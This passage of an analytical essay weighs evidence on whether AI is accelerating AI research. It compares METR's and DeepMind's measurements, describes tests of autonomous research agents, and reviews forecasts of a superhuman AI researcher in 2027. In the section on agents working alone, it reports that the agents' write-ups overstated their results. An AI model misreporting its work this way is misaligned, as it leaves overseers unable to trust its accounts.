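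The argument depends on whether people can use all that code. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every project still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code, not raise it eightfold. Either researchers found ways to replace other work with code, for example by trying an idea instead of debating it, or much of the extra code is worth less.

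A commenter on Kwa's note reported seeing the second possibility in product development. AI let their team test more ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before. Line counts cannot show which explanation applies to Anthropic. The capability index is better evidence, because code that improves nothing does not raise it.

### Do the two companies measure the same thing?

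Part of the disagreement may come from how each company's progress was measured:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed it | METR, with access to internal data | the company itself |
| What the assessment covered | benchmark scores on well-specified tasks | AI research from end to end |
| Trend in capability | about twice the earlier pace | steady |
| Main explanation for strong results | AI help with research | computing power and organisational investment |

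The two assessments used different capability indexes, and there is no reason to expect a rise on one to equal a rise on the other. METR's figure also includes models that Anthropic had not released.

The gap may also be real. A company with a better coding model, or one that lets its researchers use the model more, would get more help from AI, so an acceleration that began in one company could take months to appear elsewhere. The evidence does not justify averaging the two findings into one rate for the industry. DeepMind's result shows that a company can automate most of its coding before its pace of progress changes noticeably, but it does not refute METR's result.

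### Agents that do the research alone

At both companies people worked with AI, which makes it hard to see where AI would get stuck without them. Two tests in 2026 had AI work alone. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the models' methods would have raised it to 53 and 50.4.

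The models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Because they knew of it, their results are little evidence about whether models can invent such a method. The obstacle in this test was finding a good new idea. The agents had a usable evaluator, since they could test a training method by running it, but more attempts still did not get them close to solving the task.

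Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less clearly defined task. They took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers, one on controlling the personas of language models and one on detecting when tabular data has changed in character. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. The two papers' original authors then reviewed the papers the agent wrote.

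They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was not the problem, as the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents were poor at deciding what to do. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though neither paper met the agents' own standard for acceptance.

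More feedback did not help much. The agents had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might one day provide a reward for training better researchers. However, they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad. AI reviewers might also be too lenient, since other language models have approved most of the weak research proposals put to them.

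This was a small test, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model or one piece of software, but stronger models already exist. The larger uncertainty is how much of AI development needs this kind of research. Agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model faster, and a company might make a great deal of progress through such tasks.

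The two tests are therefore compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, where people can choose the questions and abandon bad approaches. Under the central assumptions of Karthik Tadepalli's model, AI can multiply research output by ten once it does about 60 per cent of research tasks. The tasks left to people still limit further gains, and research judgement looks likely to be among the last tasks AI takes over.

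### A faster trend or a single jump?

Sceptics can accept METR's data and still doubt that progress has sped up for good. The same rise over one year could come from a lasting change of pace or from a single unusually good model. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19:

| | Year before | Year of the rise | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump of 9 points | 10 | 19 | 10 |
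| Lasting change of pace | 10 | 19 | 19 |

The patterns look identical for the first two years, so a curve fitted to those years cannot show which is correct. A single jump would also make a curve fitted to the whole period bend upwards, and anyone who extended that curve would wrongly predict an acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models fit the first pattern, since they could show one jump with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. But the unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend, which does not fit that pattern. Including the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

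That is a good answer to the claim that nothing changed except one model. But it depends on a few models that outsiders cannot test, and the range across METR's alternative analyses starts at 1.1. METR also lists an unusually slow earlier period as a reason the true acceleration might be smaller, since part of the apparent speed-up would then be a return to normal.

More data may not resolve the matter quickly. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so fewer tasks can still distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In a METR study of public models published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

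### The case for an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the acceleration will continue. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Three months later, after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

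They estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with a simple calculation from METR's figures: 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
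| Extend the effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data. Nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. The simple extrapolations also assume that no new limit will appear. But most of them leave out the further speed-up from more automation, which would make the dates earlier.

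The February date is weak because it takes the 1.7-fold speed-up as given, though that measurement is both uncertain and surprising. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026, so part of the measured speed-up may be error. If METR's evidence were ten times as likely with a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one, a 4 per cent chance would rise to about 29 per cent. If it were 100 times as likely, the chance would rise to about 81 per cent. Lifland and colleagues do not rely only on the method that produced the February date, and adding an estimate of the speed-up in May makes that method's prediction later.

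In a typical run that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI has the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested only a few months earlier fell well short of that. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better, but a fair test would have to give them an open research question, with no human to tell them when to change course.
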